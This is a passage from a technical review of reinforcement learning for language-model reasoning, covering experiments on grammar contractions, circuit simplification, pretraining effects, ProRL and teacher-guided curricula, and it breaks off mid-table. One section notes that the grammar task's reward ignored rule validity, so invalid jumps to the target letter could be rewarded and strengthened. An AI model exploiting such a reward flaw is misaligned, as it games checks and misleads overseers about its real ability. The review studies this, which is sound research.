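Pretraining used random chains of 5 to 50 steps. Each chain began with a random word, and each step was a randomly chosen valid expansion or contraction, with extra weight on contractions. The chains had no goal, and no line combined two contractions.

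For post-training, a program expanded a target letter several times, and the model had to contract the resulting word back to that letter. The answer received a reward of 1 if its lines had the right format, each line began with the word that ended the previous one, and the last line ended in the target letter. Otherwise it received 0. The reward did not depend on whether the rewrites obeyed the grammar.

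Answers were limited to 256 tokens. Since every line contains the whole word twice, long words use up the limit quickly. At level 1, the shortest solution by single contractions fits within the limit. At level 2 it is one contraction too long, at level 3 it is two too long, and so on up to level 5. The RL problems were 60% level 1, 20% level 2 and 20% level 3, so levels 4 and 5 appeared only in the test.

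### Results before and after training

The test had 16 problems per level. The table shows how many the pretrained model solved at least once.

| Level | Contractions over the limit | 64 tries | 256 tries | 1,024 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After RL with GRPO, the model solved problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 tries. The paper shows these scores as curves averaged over three runs. RFT used the same problems as RL and drew the same number of answers from the current model. It improved faster than RL at first, especially on easier problems, and then levelled off. RL overtook it and kept improving, with the largest lead on the hardest problems.

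The pretrained model solved a few problems at levels 2 and 3. Single contractions can't solve those problems within the limit, so each success must have included some kind of shortcut, valid or not. RL therefore had a few shortcuts to reinforce from the start, which Qu's experiment suggests it needs. The progress from levels 1 to 3 to levels 4 and 5 also resembles Yuan and colleagues' result, in which a model practised pairs of functions and then solved longer chains.

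### From single contractions to shortcuts

Abdulsalam and colleagues sorted the contractions in the model's answers into four types. A primitive contraction uses one rule of the grammar, such as iq → s. A macro contraction combines several successive primitive contractions into one step. For example, qiq → a applies iq → s and then qs → a. A parallel contraction applies independent rules at once. For example, ndiq → qs applies both nd → q and iq → s. Any other contraction, such as nd → a, is spurious.

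Early in RL, successful answers consisted mostly of primitive contractions, and the model got better at those. Macro contractions began to increase around iteration 5,000 and overtook primitive ones around 12,500. Parallel contractions appeared later and increased steadily. The late gains on hard problems fit this order, because those problems need answers with fewer lines.

To test whether the model was accumulating shortcuts or just finding one by luck each time, the researchers distinguished each macro rule, such as qiq → a, from its individual uses. They counted a rule as discovered when it first appeared and as reused when it appeared again at a later checkpoint. Discoveries peaked at around iteration 10,000 but continued throughout training. By the end, most macro contractions used rules that had already appeared. The model trained with RFT discovered fewer rules and reused them less.

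Some of the rise in reuse is automatic, because even a model that picked at random from a fixed set of shortcuts would repeat itself more often as the list of known rules grew. The growing number of macro contractions in successful answers is better evidence that the model had learned to rely on them.

### Why rejection fine-tuning stalled

RL and RFT both produced many non-primitive contractions, but a large share of RFT's were spurious throughout training. RL kept spurious contractions rare and produced more valid ones than RFT did, so its advantage did not come simply from trying more shortcuts.

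Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by what each method does with failures. Suppose a model writes G answers to a problem and n of them succeed. Some feature, such as a particular shortcut, appears in a of the successes and b of the failures. Adding up the GRPO advantages of all the answers that contain the feature gives

√(n(G − n)) × (a/n − b/(G − n))

The square root is always positive, so the sign depends on the part in brackets. GRPO strengthens a feature if it is more common in a group's successes than in its failures, and weakens it if it is less common. RFT discards the failures and trains on every line of the successes.

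In a group of eight answers with two successes, each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Three features might then fare as follows:

| Feature | Successes containing it (of 2) | Failures containing it (of 6) | Total GRPO advantage | Examples for RFT to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid shortcut | 2 | 1 | +2.89 | 2 |
| Spurious rewrite | 1 | 4 | −0.58 | 1 |
| Contraction found in every answer | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

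The spurious rewrite appeared in one successful attempt by chance. RFT trains the model to reproduce it along with the useful lines, while GRPO makes it less likely because it appears in two thirds of the failures and only half of the successes.

In principle, RFT can still work. The spurious rewrite appears in five of the eight answers (62.5%) but in only half of the successes, so a model that copied the successes perfectly would use it less than before. The paper proves that with unlimited samples and very small updates, RFT moves the model in the same direction as RL on the same reward. The two methods differ in the experiment because the samples were small. A group of four answers may contain only one success, and RFT then copies everything in that answer, including any spurious rewrite.

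The formula is a simplified account of one group, and leaves out the limit on step size and the penalty for drifting from the pretrained model. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, ran a more direct test by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on successes and failures separately in mathematics. Training only on successes raised pass@1, but the model did worse than its base model when given more than eight tries. Training only on failures improved results at almost every number of tries, and pass@256 matched or exceeded the base model's. Failures therefore carry useful information, though Zhu and colleagues conclude that training on them refines what the model already knows and doesn't introduce new behaviour.

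RFT may also plateau because the model's answers become less varied. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in mathematics, where training on successes was ahead early and GRPO was ahead later. They attribute this change to a rapid fall in the variety of the model's answers. But GRPO finished only slightly ahead, averaging 56.3% on three tests against 56.1% for a refined version of RFT that kept sampling from the current model. In the grammar, RFT kept producing many kinds of shortcut, so a lack of variety can't easily explain the whole difference there.

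*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) found a larger gap between GRPO and RFT on computer-generated counting problems. After training on the same 73 problems, GRPO scored 77.8% and RFT 66.9%, although only RFT's settings had been tuned. This version of RFT drew all its training answers from the base model at the start. Sampling new answers in three rounds raised its score to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap. The rest could come from learning from failures, but also from GRPO's much more frequent resampling, higher learning rate or larger number of answers. The gap did not come from newly solvable problems, since with 64 tries the base model solved 98% of a set of 100 problems and the GRPO models solved about 96%.

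### What pretraining had to supply

Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied the pretraining data, using a weight that made contractions more likely whenever one was possible. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, the chance of a contraction is 1/4 at a weight of 1 and 4/7 at a weight of 4, the weight used in the main experiment. Models pretrained with a low weight never reliably developed macro or parallel contractions during RL. With higher weights, both kinds appeared earlier and in larger numbers.

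A higher weight makes contractions more common overall and more likely to follow one another. To separate these effects, the researchers prepared another dataset with about as many contractions as a weight of 2 gives, but fewer in a row. The model trained on it behaved much like the one with a weight of 1. The higher weight therefore helped by giving the model practice in carrying out several contractions in succession, which RL could later compress into one line. This is a more specific requirement than knowing each rule, and it may help explain why skill at single operations was not enough in several of the experiments on combining skills.

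### A test on Boolean circuits

Every macro rule in the grammar is a fixed string, so the model might just have memorised a list of rewarded replacements. To find out whether RL can teach a more general operation, Abdulsalam and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model about a hundred times larger, on the task of simplifying logical circuits.

A circuit is a list of gates, each computing a true or false value from earlier values. An XOR gate gives true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. In the circuit g1 = B XOR B, g2 = A XOR g1, the first gate is always false, so the second always equals A. A model working one gate at a time needs two lines to show this, while a macro rewrites A XOR (B XOR B) as A in one step.

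The researchers replaced the gate names with meaningless tokens so that the model couldn't use what it knew about XOR, and they changed the variable names for every problem. They first used SFT to teach the model what the tokens meant and how to eliminate one gate at a time, without showing it any of the macros they later analysed. They then trained it with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers of at most 128 tokens.

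The test set had 40 circuits at each of five levels. The SFT model solved 39 at the easiest level, where solving one gate at a time fit within the line limit. At the other four levels, the gate-by-gate solution was one to four lines too long, and the SFT model rarely succeeded even in 1,024 tries. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at these levels within 16 tries. A program checked every line, and every successful answer was valid throughout. Every success above the easiest level used at least one macro.

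The macros also worked with new variable names, and one of them was a pattern that training had never required:

| Pattern | Required during RL | Correct uses on test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) becomes X | yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) becomes X | yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) becomes X | no | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X becomes X | no | 0 of 11 |

The model did transfer what it learned to the third pattern, but that pattern is similar to the first two. All three remove a part of the circuit whose value never changes, and the third has the same inner part as the first, Y XOR Y. The model never used the fourth pattern, which has no constant part. RL had taught the model a general way to skip lines when part of a circuit is constant. This is more than memorizing particular strings, but much narrower than a general ability to simplify circuits.

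### A missing solution or too little room

The pretrained model's zeros at levels 4 and 5 of the grammar test follow almost directly from how the levels were defined, so they are not strong evidence that it lacked the ability. A model that writes one contraction per line cannot finish those problems in 256 tokens, however well it contracts. With a higher limit, it might solve some of them. The paper reports no such test, though a somewhat higher limit would have been possible because the pretraining sequences were 512 tokens long.

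At level 1, a solution by single contractions fits within the limit, but the pretrained model still missed 6 of 16 problems in 1,024 tries. It had been trained on aimless chains, and never to reduce a word to a single letter. This suggests that more room would probably have helped with some of the harder problems but not made the model reliable on them. Lack of room is a more likely explanation for the failures on harder circuits in the circuit test. The SFT model solved nearly every circuit that fit within the limit, and the harder ones needed only one to four more lines.

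In ordinary reasoning models, the length limit can determine whether a trained model scores higher than its starting model. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per answer. On AIME problems, the trained model scored 34.8 points higher than its starting model at that limit, but 30.2 points lower when both could use 64,000 tokens. Making the trained model continue reasoning did not restore the lost accuracy on these problems. Zavidnyi and colleagues conclude that training had compressed the model's reasoning and not merely taught it to stop early. It is unknown whether RL in the grammar also reduced accuracy at longer lengths.

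*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released RL models with their starting models on physics and mathematics. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in scores came from whether the model finished within the limit. On problems where RL had helped at the lower limit, the RL models scored 0.68 and the starting models 0.44, but with 64,000 tokens the starting models reached 0.80. Yang also looked for decisive steps in the RL models' physics solutions that the starting models had never written, and found one among 109. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new reasoning patterns emerge from RL in their arithmetic experiments. So RL can produce new steps, as the grammar shows, but it may rarely do so in models that have already learned a wide range of steps from other data.

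The sample is also small. Even if the pretrained model solves none of 16 problems, it might still be able to solve up to 17% of such problems in 1,024 tries, at 95% confidence. Levels 4 and 5 contain longer problems of the same kind as those in training, so success on them partly depends on handling greater length.

The reward also ignores whether the rewrites are valid, so a model could jump from any word to a random letter and be right one time in 20. Within 16 tries, it would succeed at least once on 56% of problems. The scores at 16 tries therefore mean little without the finding that RL kept spurious contractions rare. The paper's main text implies that the prompt contains only the word, but its appendix says that the model is also given the target letter. If the appendix is right, one invalid jump to that letter would always earn the reward, and GRPO, which compares attempts and favours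 those that succeed, would strengthen it. The circuit test does not have this weakness, since every counted solution passed a line-by-line check.

The valid shortcuts are harder to explain away. To write qiq → a, the model has to do two contractions without writing down the word in between, and no line of its pretraining data did this. Raising the limit would reduce the pretrained model's need for such a step but would not train the model to take one. Running both models at several limits, and counting only fully valid answers, would show how many problems became solvable because of the shortcuts and how many the pretrained model could already solve with more space.

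## The same reinforcement learning after different pretraining

The grammar model reliably developed shortcuts during RL only if its pretraining data had contained runs of several contractions. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) varied pretraining more systematically. They trained small models from scratch on arithmetic word problems, so they knew exactly what each model had been trained on before RL. RL raised pass@128 only on problems harder than those in pretraining, and it transferred skills to a different setting only if the model had already been exposed to that setting. Other controlled experiments also found that pretraining largely determines what RL can achieve. Together, these experiments explain some, but not all, of the disagreements about RL.

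### Arithmetic problems of known difficulty

Each problem begins as a graph of quantities, some of which are calculated from others by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The number of operations sets the difficulty. A program then turns the graph into a story about animals in zoos, teachers in schools or films at festivals. Zhang and colleagues could therefore vary the difficulty and the setting independently.

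The researchers pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of these problems with worked solutions. In the main experiment, the pretraining problems required 2 to 10 operations in all three settings. The researchers then trained the models with GRPO on about 200,000 problems from a chosen range of difficulty. One experiment added a mid-training stage between pretraining and GRPO, which continued next-token prediction on worked solutions, mostly to problems of 11 to 14 operations.

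A program checked every solution and counted it as correct only if each required quantity had the right value and depended on the right earlier quantities. Lucky guesses therefore can't inflate pass@128, and a model can't gain by skipping steps to save space, as it could in the grammar experiment.

### Problems just beyond the base model's reach

Given 128 tries per problem, the pretrained model could solve nearly all problems with 2 to 10 operations, some with 11 to 14, and almost none with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues then ran RL separately on problems with 7 to 10, 9 to 12, 11 to 14, and 17 to 20 operations.

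On the problems covered by pretraining, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which was already close to 100%. On harder problems, the result depended on the RL data. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both in that range and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which had appeared in neither stage of training. When the RL problems were easier (7 to 10 operations) or much harder (17 to 20), the training reward soon levelled off. GRPO provides little training signal when nearly all the answers in a group succeed or nearly all fail, which would explain both cases.

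The gain on the hardest problems is good evidence of expanded support, because the base model's pass@128 was near zero across a range of problems, which means its success rate on most of them was far below 1%.

Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the model's *edge of competence*. They advise developers to choose RL problems that the model fails on a single try but solves when given many, and to update the selection as the model improves.

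They also kept the RL data fixed at 11 to 14 operations and varied the share of the hardest problems in pretraining. RL helped most when that share was about 20%, raising pass@128 on problems of 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. It helped less when pretraining covered hard problems thoroughly or included almost none. The models with more hard problems in pretraining were still better after RL, so gaps in pretraining can make RL look more effective without producing a better final model.

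In another experiment, most of the reward depended on the share of correct steps instead of the final answer. This raised pass@1 on the hardest problems by 4 to 5 points.

### How much exposure a new setting needs

To test transfer to a new setting, Zhang and colleagues pretrained the model on plenty of zoo problems of every difficulty, but few or no school problems. The table combines three of their experiments.

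| School problems in pretraining | School problems in RL | Result on school problems |
|---|---|---|
| None, or 0.1% with two operations each | 50% | RL did not help |
| 1%, with two operations each | 50% | Strong gains, even at 20 operations |
| 1%, with two operations each | 0–1% | Little transfer |
| 1%, with two operations each | 10% | pass@128 rose by more than 76 points |
| 0.1%, with 2 to 20 operations | 0% | Substantial transfer |

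With only simple school examples, the minimum was therefore between 0.1% and 1% of pretraining. The model could learn long chains of reasoning from zoo problems and apply them to schools if it had seen the basic school vocabulary and RL included some school problems. In the last row, however, 0.1% was enough because the examples included complex problems, even with no school problems in RL, so 1% is not a general threshold.

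One percent is also still a lot of data. If the shares refer to tokens, it is about 100 million tokens, or at least 49,000 problems at the maximum length of 2,048 tokens each. The experiment doesn't show whether a model needs a certain proportion of examples or a certain number.

### Dividing compute between mid-training and RL

Mid-training may explain why the same RL works much better on some open models than on others. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues observed large differences in how Qwen2.5-3B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B-Base, two models of similar size, responded to RL. According to Zhang and colleagues, the project then mid-trained Llama models on structured reasoning data, and these models responded to RL about as well as stronger Qwen models.

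Zhang and colleagues tested how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and RL. By an estimate like the one Chu and colleagues used, each RL token takes as much compute as 5/3 mid-training tokens, because GRPO also generates the token and runs the reference model on it. With six answers per problem and 2,048 tokens per answer, one RL problem takes as much compute as 20,480 tokens of mid-training.

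The best split of compute between mid-training and RL depended on the target problems. On problems of 11 to 14 operations, which both stages covered, spending 20% on RL gave the highest pass@1. On problems of 15 to 20 operations, spending 80% on RL gave the highest pass@1 at every budget. The paper's headline result is that mid-training plus RL beat RL alone by 10.8 points on these hardest problems.

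That advantage did not hold for every measure and budget. With a budget equivalent to 4.2 billion tokens, the 80% division also gave the best pass@128 on the hardest problems, but from 8.4 billion upwards RL alone did better. Mid-training may therefore mainly help a model get started when there isn't much compute for RL. It also gave the model more information to learn from, because it provided complete worked solutions while RL provided only a reward for each answer.

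### Which answer format RL amplifies

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) had earlier used controlled pretraining to study which of several ways of answering learned in pretraining a model would use after RL. They pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical documents and up to three sets of questions with answers. TinyGSM has solutions written as short Python programs, OpenMathInstruct1 has solutions that use code in a different format, and OpenMathInstruct2 has solutions in ordinary language. The researchers could tell from a model's output which format it was using. They then trained the models on GSM8K problems, mostly with PPO.

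| Model size | Question sets in pretraining | Format after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 150M | All three | TinyGSM |
| 150M | TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM |
| 150M | TinyGSM and eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 |
| 1B | All three | Ordinary language |

RL nearly always made one format dominant, often within the first pass over the data, and most of the gain in accuracy came at the same time. Sometimes the format that became dominant had been less common or less accurate than another at the start. In the second row, the model began by using OpenMathInstruct1's format for 62% of its answers and TinyGSM's for 28%, but it switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's. In the third row, TinyGSM answers were more accurate at the start, but RL amplified the other format and accuracy got worse. The larger model moved to ordinary language, although that was its least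 common format at first and TinyGSM's was more accurate.

In the 150M model that had seen all three sets, pass@64 fell slightly as one format became dominant. Making the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model ten times as strong preserved some variety in formats and held pass@64 steady. Pass@1 was about the same, so the model didn't have to lose its other formats to become more accurate.

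RL did more than select a format, since it also raised scores on MATH-500, a harder test than GSM8K. After RL on GSM8K alone, a 1B model pretrained on all three question sets improved from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH-500. A model whose only question set was TinyGSM, which has no problems modelled on MATH-500, improved from 4.8% to 9.6%.

### Selecting a strategy and improving it

Krishnamurthy and colleagues separated these two effects in experiments on arithmetic with arbitrary symbols. They call the first *strategy selection*: RL teaches a model which of its existing methods to use on each problem. They call the second *strategy improvement*: the model gets better at carrying out a method it already has.

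The problems came in two types. In an evaluation problem, the model gets a starting number and a series of operations and has to find the result. In an inversion problem, it gets the operations and the result and has to find the starting number. All the arithmetic wraps around at 11. Suppose that adding 3 and then 1 to an unknown number gives 3. Backward reasoning undoes the steps, giving 3 − 1 = 2 and then 2 − 3 = −1, which wraps around to 10. Forward reasoning builds the equation x + 4 = 3 and solves it. Backward reasoning is easier for inversion and forward reasoning is easier for evaluation, but either method can solve both types.

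The researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on 2,048 problems of two to five steps, using forward solutions, backward solutions or a random mixture of the two. They then ran RL either on problems of the same length or on problems of six to nine steps. The table gives pass@1 on problems of six to nine steps, listing inversion first and evaluation second.

| Training | Backward only | Forward only | Mixture |
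|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.9% / 11.9% | 10.7% / 97.1% | 27.1% / 64.3% |
| SFT, then RL on 2–5 steps | 25.6% / 10.1% | 9.3% / 91.7% | 32.2% / 91.5% |
| SFT, then RL on 6–9 steps | 96.0% / 11.6% | 11.0% / 99.3% | 94.1% / 97.1% |

Krishnamurthy and colleagues measured selection with a simple program that classified each solution as forward or backward. The mixed model chose at random at first and learned to match the method to the problem within about 40 training steps. They measured improvement by tracking how often the model chose the suitable method but still got the wrong answer. These errors became rarer over a longer period. The backward-only model is a cleaner test of improvement because it had no other method to select. Its score on inversion rose from 38.9% to 96.0%, but only after RL on longer problems.

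The table suggests that selection and improvement contributed about equally to the gains, though the paper describes selection as the main source. If the mixed model had always chosen the better method and carried it out as well as the single-method models did after SFT, it would have scored about 39% on inversion and 97% on evaluation, raising its overall score from 47% to about 70%. After RL, it scored 95.7%, so roughly half of the gain came from improvement.

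Unlike Zhao and colleagues' models, the mixed model kept both methods, because each was better for one type of problem. When evaluation problems made up 90% of the RL data, the model used forward reasoning about 90% of the time. So a method can become much more common after RL simply because it suits most of the training problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that this may explain why RL makes some models backtrack and check their work more often.

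They saw no new reasoning patterns emerge. The forward-only model never learned to work backwards, although doing so would have solved the inversion problems it kept failing. But RL had little useful signal to learn from. With only 11 possible answers, random guessing succeeds 9% of the time, and the model's 10.7% on inversion was barely above that. Most of the rewarded answers were probably lucky, and rewarding them would not have led the model towards a better method. The result therefore doesn't rule out RL inventing a method under other conditions.

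### When worked solutions are rare

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically how selection can produce a large gain. In its main task, parity, the model receives a list of d values, each +1 or −1, and must find their product. A fraction p of the pretraining examples show the running product after each value, and the rest give only the final answer.

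Each step of a long solution is easy to learn, but finding the product of 50 values in a single step is extremely hard. During pretraining the model therefore learns the long method and uses it about as often as it appears in the data. Otherwise it guesses, and half its guesses are right. Its accuracy when sampling is p + (1 − p)/2, where p is the fraction of the time it uses the long method.

If the model instead always writes its most probable token, its accuracy is no better than chance whenever p is below 1/3. A long solution begins with the first value in the list, and a one-token guess matches that value half the time, so the first value is always the most probable first token. The model then either continues with a long solution, which has probability p, or stops because the token was a guess, which has probability (1 − p)/2. Stopping is more likely when (1 − p)/2 > p, that is, when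 p < 1/3.

RL changes the balance because long solutions succeed more often. Suppose each round trains the model only on its own correct answers, which include all the long solutions and half of the guesses. The share of long solutions then becomes

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p)

which doubles the odds of a long solution in every round. Starting from 5%, the share rises to 9.5%, 17.4%, 29.6% and 45.7%. After the fourth round it is above 1/3, and the model gets every answer right even when it always takes the most probable token.

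Tsilivis and colleagues proved this for a simplified linear model with a reward that checks the whole solution, and found the same behaviour in transformers, the usual architecture for language models. With 50 values, and with long solutions making up 25% of the data, a transformer's accuracy was still at chance after more than 10 million pretraining examples, but RL raised it to 100% almost immediately.

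This is pure sharpening by the definitions used here, since the model already wrote a complete correct solution in a quarter of its tries. But sharpening can matter a great deal in practice. In this case, it raised the accuracy of the model's most probable answer from chance to perfect, which more pretraining on the same data would not have done in any reasonable time.

The explanation also predicts when RL will fail. In a similar experiment on multiplication, RL raised accuracy on five-digit numbers from almost 0% to almost 100%. With seven-digit numbers and worked solutions in only 10% of the data, the model did not learn the long method in pretraining in any of three runs, and RL could not make up for it.

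The results were less clear-cut with real language. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, keeping the worked solution in only 5% of examples. After some RL, it soon performed as well as a model fine-tuned on all the worked solutions. It then surpassed that model, and its answers no longer resembled the fine-tuning data. The researchers suggest that the model was drawing on its original pretraining in this later phase.

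### RL before pretraining is finished

Bansal and colleagues trained a 1B model on 50 billion tokens, about 20% of them mathematics, and saved many checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint they ran RL (GRPO) directly, SFT on one worked solution per problem, or SFT followed by RL.

After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and it also raised pass@8 and pass@32. When SFT came first, it raised pass@32 by a large amount, and the RL that followed raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that RL expands what a base model can do, and that the sharpening reported elsewhere results from the SFT that usually comes before RL.

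The difference is partly due to the starting points. From 10 billion tokens onwards, the model with direct RL and the model with SFT then RL reached about the same pass@32. Direct RL started from a lower pass@32, whereas SFT had already produced most of the gain before RL began. SFT on all of the roughly 23 worked solutions available for each problem gave a higher pass@8 and pass@32 than either. So direct RL expanded the range of problems the base checkpoint could solve, but not beyond what supervised training could reach.

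The earliest results also depended on the random seed. For checkpoints before 10 billion tokens, Bansal and colleagues ran RL with four seeds and reported the best. An unfavourable seed at 4 billion tokens barely improved pass@1 and lowered pass@32, although its training reward looked nearly the same as a favourable seed's.

On the harder MATH test, direct RL improved pass@1, pass@8 and pass@32 by 5 to 10 points but never matched SFT. Increasing the model's size to 4 billion parameters raised its scores without making RL more effective. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the 1B model's pretraining greatly increased the gain from RL, and direct RL then matched SFT.

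### Disagreements that pretraining does and doesn't explain

Yuan and colleagues attributed the sharpening found in mathematics to base models already being able to solve most of the test problems with enough tries, and the results of Zhang and colleagues support this explanation. Heavy practice in pretraining would explain why base models can solve them, but this is an inference, because the models' developers have not published the pretraining data.

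"Headroom" also means different things in different experiments. Zhao and colleagues found that 150M models gained the most in pass@1 from RL when pretraining had repeated TinyGSM the most times. Pass@1 can improve a lot when a model knows a method but uses it unreliably, so this result doesn't contradict the finding that RL adds less after thorough pretraining. For that finding, Zhang and colleagues measured pass@128, which can improve only if some problems are still out of reach.

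SFT cannot be the general cause of sharpening, because the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested went straight from base model to RL. But the Qwen base models among them may have seen so many worked solutions before RL that a separate SFT stage would have made little difference.

The dispute over combining skills also remains, because the models of Zhang and colleagues had already trained on long chains in pretraining. Their progress from 10 operations to 20 therefore doesn't explain how RL might teach a model to combine skills it has only used separately.

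Zhou's results complicate the advice to train at the edge of competence, because ordinary GRPO made the model much worse at problems that the base model rarely solved. The two findings could both be true if a model improves on such problems when it practises them enough to solve some, and gets worse at them when most of the updates come from easier problems. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

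## Training on problems the model almost never solves

GRPO gets no training signal from a problem while every sampled answer is wrong, so ordinary RL gets little from the problems that would best show a new ability. One approach is to train for much longer, in the hope that practice on other problems will help the model solve the hard ones. The best-known attempt, ProRL, which Nvidia researchers released in May 2025, made few new problems solvable, and the model lost more than it gained. Another approach is to give the model a little help from a stronger one. This produced larger gains, but the experiments do not cleanly separate the stronger model's contribution from that of RL.

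### How ProRL kept a long run going

ProRL began with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the same small distilled model that Hu, Zhu and colleagues trained. According to *RLVE* (2025), a later project that continued from ProRL's second version, the training data contained about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, logic, science and instruction following, and the run took over 20,000 GPU hours. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper by some of ProRL's developers, reports that the second version ran for 3,000 steps, with 16 sampled answers per problem.

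Long RL runs tend to stall because the model's answers become too similar. ProRL used several methods to prevent this. It trained only on groups of answers that included both right and wrong ones. It let a token's probability rise by more in one update than it could fall, which gave rare tokens more room to become likely. It also penalised drift from a reference model, but periodically replaced that reference so that the penalty would not hold the model near its starting point.

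None of this creates a reward where there was none, so progress on a problem the model almost never solves still depends on a lucky sample or on training on other problems.

The defences kept the model's wording varied, but its final answers became less varied. Wu and colleagues measured entropy, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly over the options. ProRL's average entropy per token, which reflects uncertainty about what to write next, rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Some of that fall came from more answers being right, since accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%.

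### Which problems came within reach

Wu and colleagues summarise the ProRL paper as arguing that RL merely sharpens the base model in areas where it is already well trained, but can substantially expand its reasoning elsewhere. They tested this claim on Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated puzzles, focusing on those ProRL's developers had described as hard for the starting model. The table gives the starting model's score first and ProRL's second.

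| Puzzle | One try | Largest number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| Dice problems | 0% / 18% | 100% / 100% (8,192 tries) |
| Colouring a graph with 20 points | 0% / 88% | 90% / 100% (4,096 tries) |
| Transforming rows of digits (arc_1d) | 1% / 4% | 57% / 68% (2,048 tries) |
| Planning (boxnet) | 2% / 10% | 35% / 49% (16,384 tries) |
| Family relationships | 14% / 84% | 100% / 88% (1,024 tries) |
| Power functions | 47% / 62% | 100% / 90% (1,024 tries) |

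The starting model could solve at least some puzzles of every type that ProRL could solve. The dice problems came closest to being an exception, because the starting model solved none of them in four tries. It solved them all with 8,192 tries, so training had not extended what the model could solve. Nor had it done so for eight other puzzle types, including prime factorisation, geometry and smaller graphs. ProRL kept a lead in the next three rows of the table, though the starting model had nearly caught up on graph colouring. In the last two rows, ProRL could no longer solve some questions that the starting model could.

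The dice scores have an unexplained jump. The starting model gained 6 points between 1,024 and 2,048 tries, then 32 points over the next 2,048. If the model and the grading stay the same, new successes should become rarer as sampling continues, so twice as many extra tries should add at most about 12 points on average. The samples for the largest numbers of tries may have come from a different setup.

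Answer format also affected the comparison, because under strict grading a model that has only learned the format can appear to have learned to solve the puzzle. The starting model often gave answers in a form that the grader rejected, such as digits without spaces in arc_1d or badly structured lists in boxnet. ProRL, which had trained on Reasoning Gym, generally used the right form. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and accepted more formats, so their scores differ from those that ProRL's developers reported.

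On standard tests, the first version of ProRL solved 36 questions that its starting model had failed in all of at least 2,048 tries. Sixteen of these were programming problems, ten were university science problems and only five were mathematics. It also failed 163 questions that the starting model had solved, for a net loss of 127, the same as the second version's.

Training may even have moved the model further from solving some of the questions it still failed. On olympiad problems that the model failed both before and after training, Wu and colleagues measured its perplexity on reasoning written by Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well, rose from 5.98 before training to 9.55 after it. The increase may partly reflect a difference in writing style, but it gives no sign that longer training was bringing the model closer to solving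 these problems.

### More answers per problem, or new problems

Liu and colleagues accept that ProRL had plateaued by 3,000 steps, and attribute this to the small number of answers sampled per problem. In their simplified model of a single update, rewarding the correct tokens that were sampled always helps, but the update can also take probability away from correct tokens that were not sampled. Sampling more answers leaves fewer correct tokens unsampled, which reduces this harm, and also finds rare successes more often. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, 512 answers include at least one success 40% of the time, compared with 2% for 16 answers.

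Liu and colleagues continued the training with either 16 or 512 answers per problem. With 16 answers, 535 more steps raised the mathematics score from 61.69 to 62.02 and the Reasoning Gym score from 61.29 to 61.45. With 512 answers, 191 steps raised them to 63.03 and 63.09. The 512-answer run took longer in total, but it was already ahead after fewer hours than the 16-answer run took. On a few tests neither method helped consistently, and they suggest that even 512 answers may be too few for some of the harder problems.

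*RLVE* continued training the ProRL model on new problems, using programs that generate them and adjust their difficulty to the model. The model's average score rose by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU hours, while another 3,600 GPU hours of training on the original problems raised it by only 0.49 points. The model had therefore already learned much of what it could from ProRL's data. But an average score could rise without the model becoming able to solve any problem it couldn't solve before. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of answers per problem from 8 to 32 in their experiment, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

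### A few solutions from a teacher

Cai and colleagues use a teacher to get past the failed groups. Their method, boundary-aware curriculum RL, first tests which problems the current model can solve. It samples up to 256 answers to each of about 1,950 mathematics problems, repeats this with three random seeds, and sorts the problems into five bands by the average position of the first correct answer. The table shows the bands and how many problems fell into each for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the models they used.

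| Band | First correct answer | Before training | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1st | 141 | 1,070 | 1,248 |
| Medium | 2nd to 8th | 970 | 689 | 535 |
| Hard | after the 8th, up to the 32nd | 526 | 68 | 49 |
| Frontier | after the 32nd, up to the 256th | 198 | 80 | 71 |
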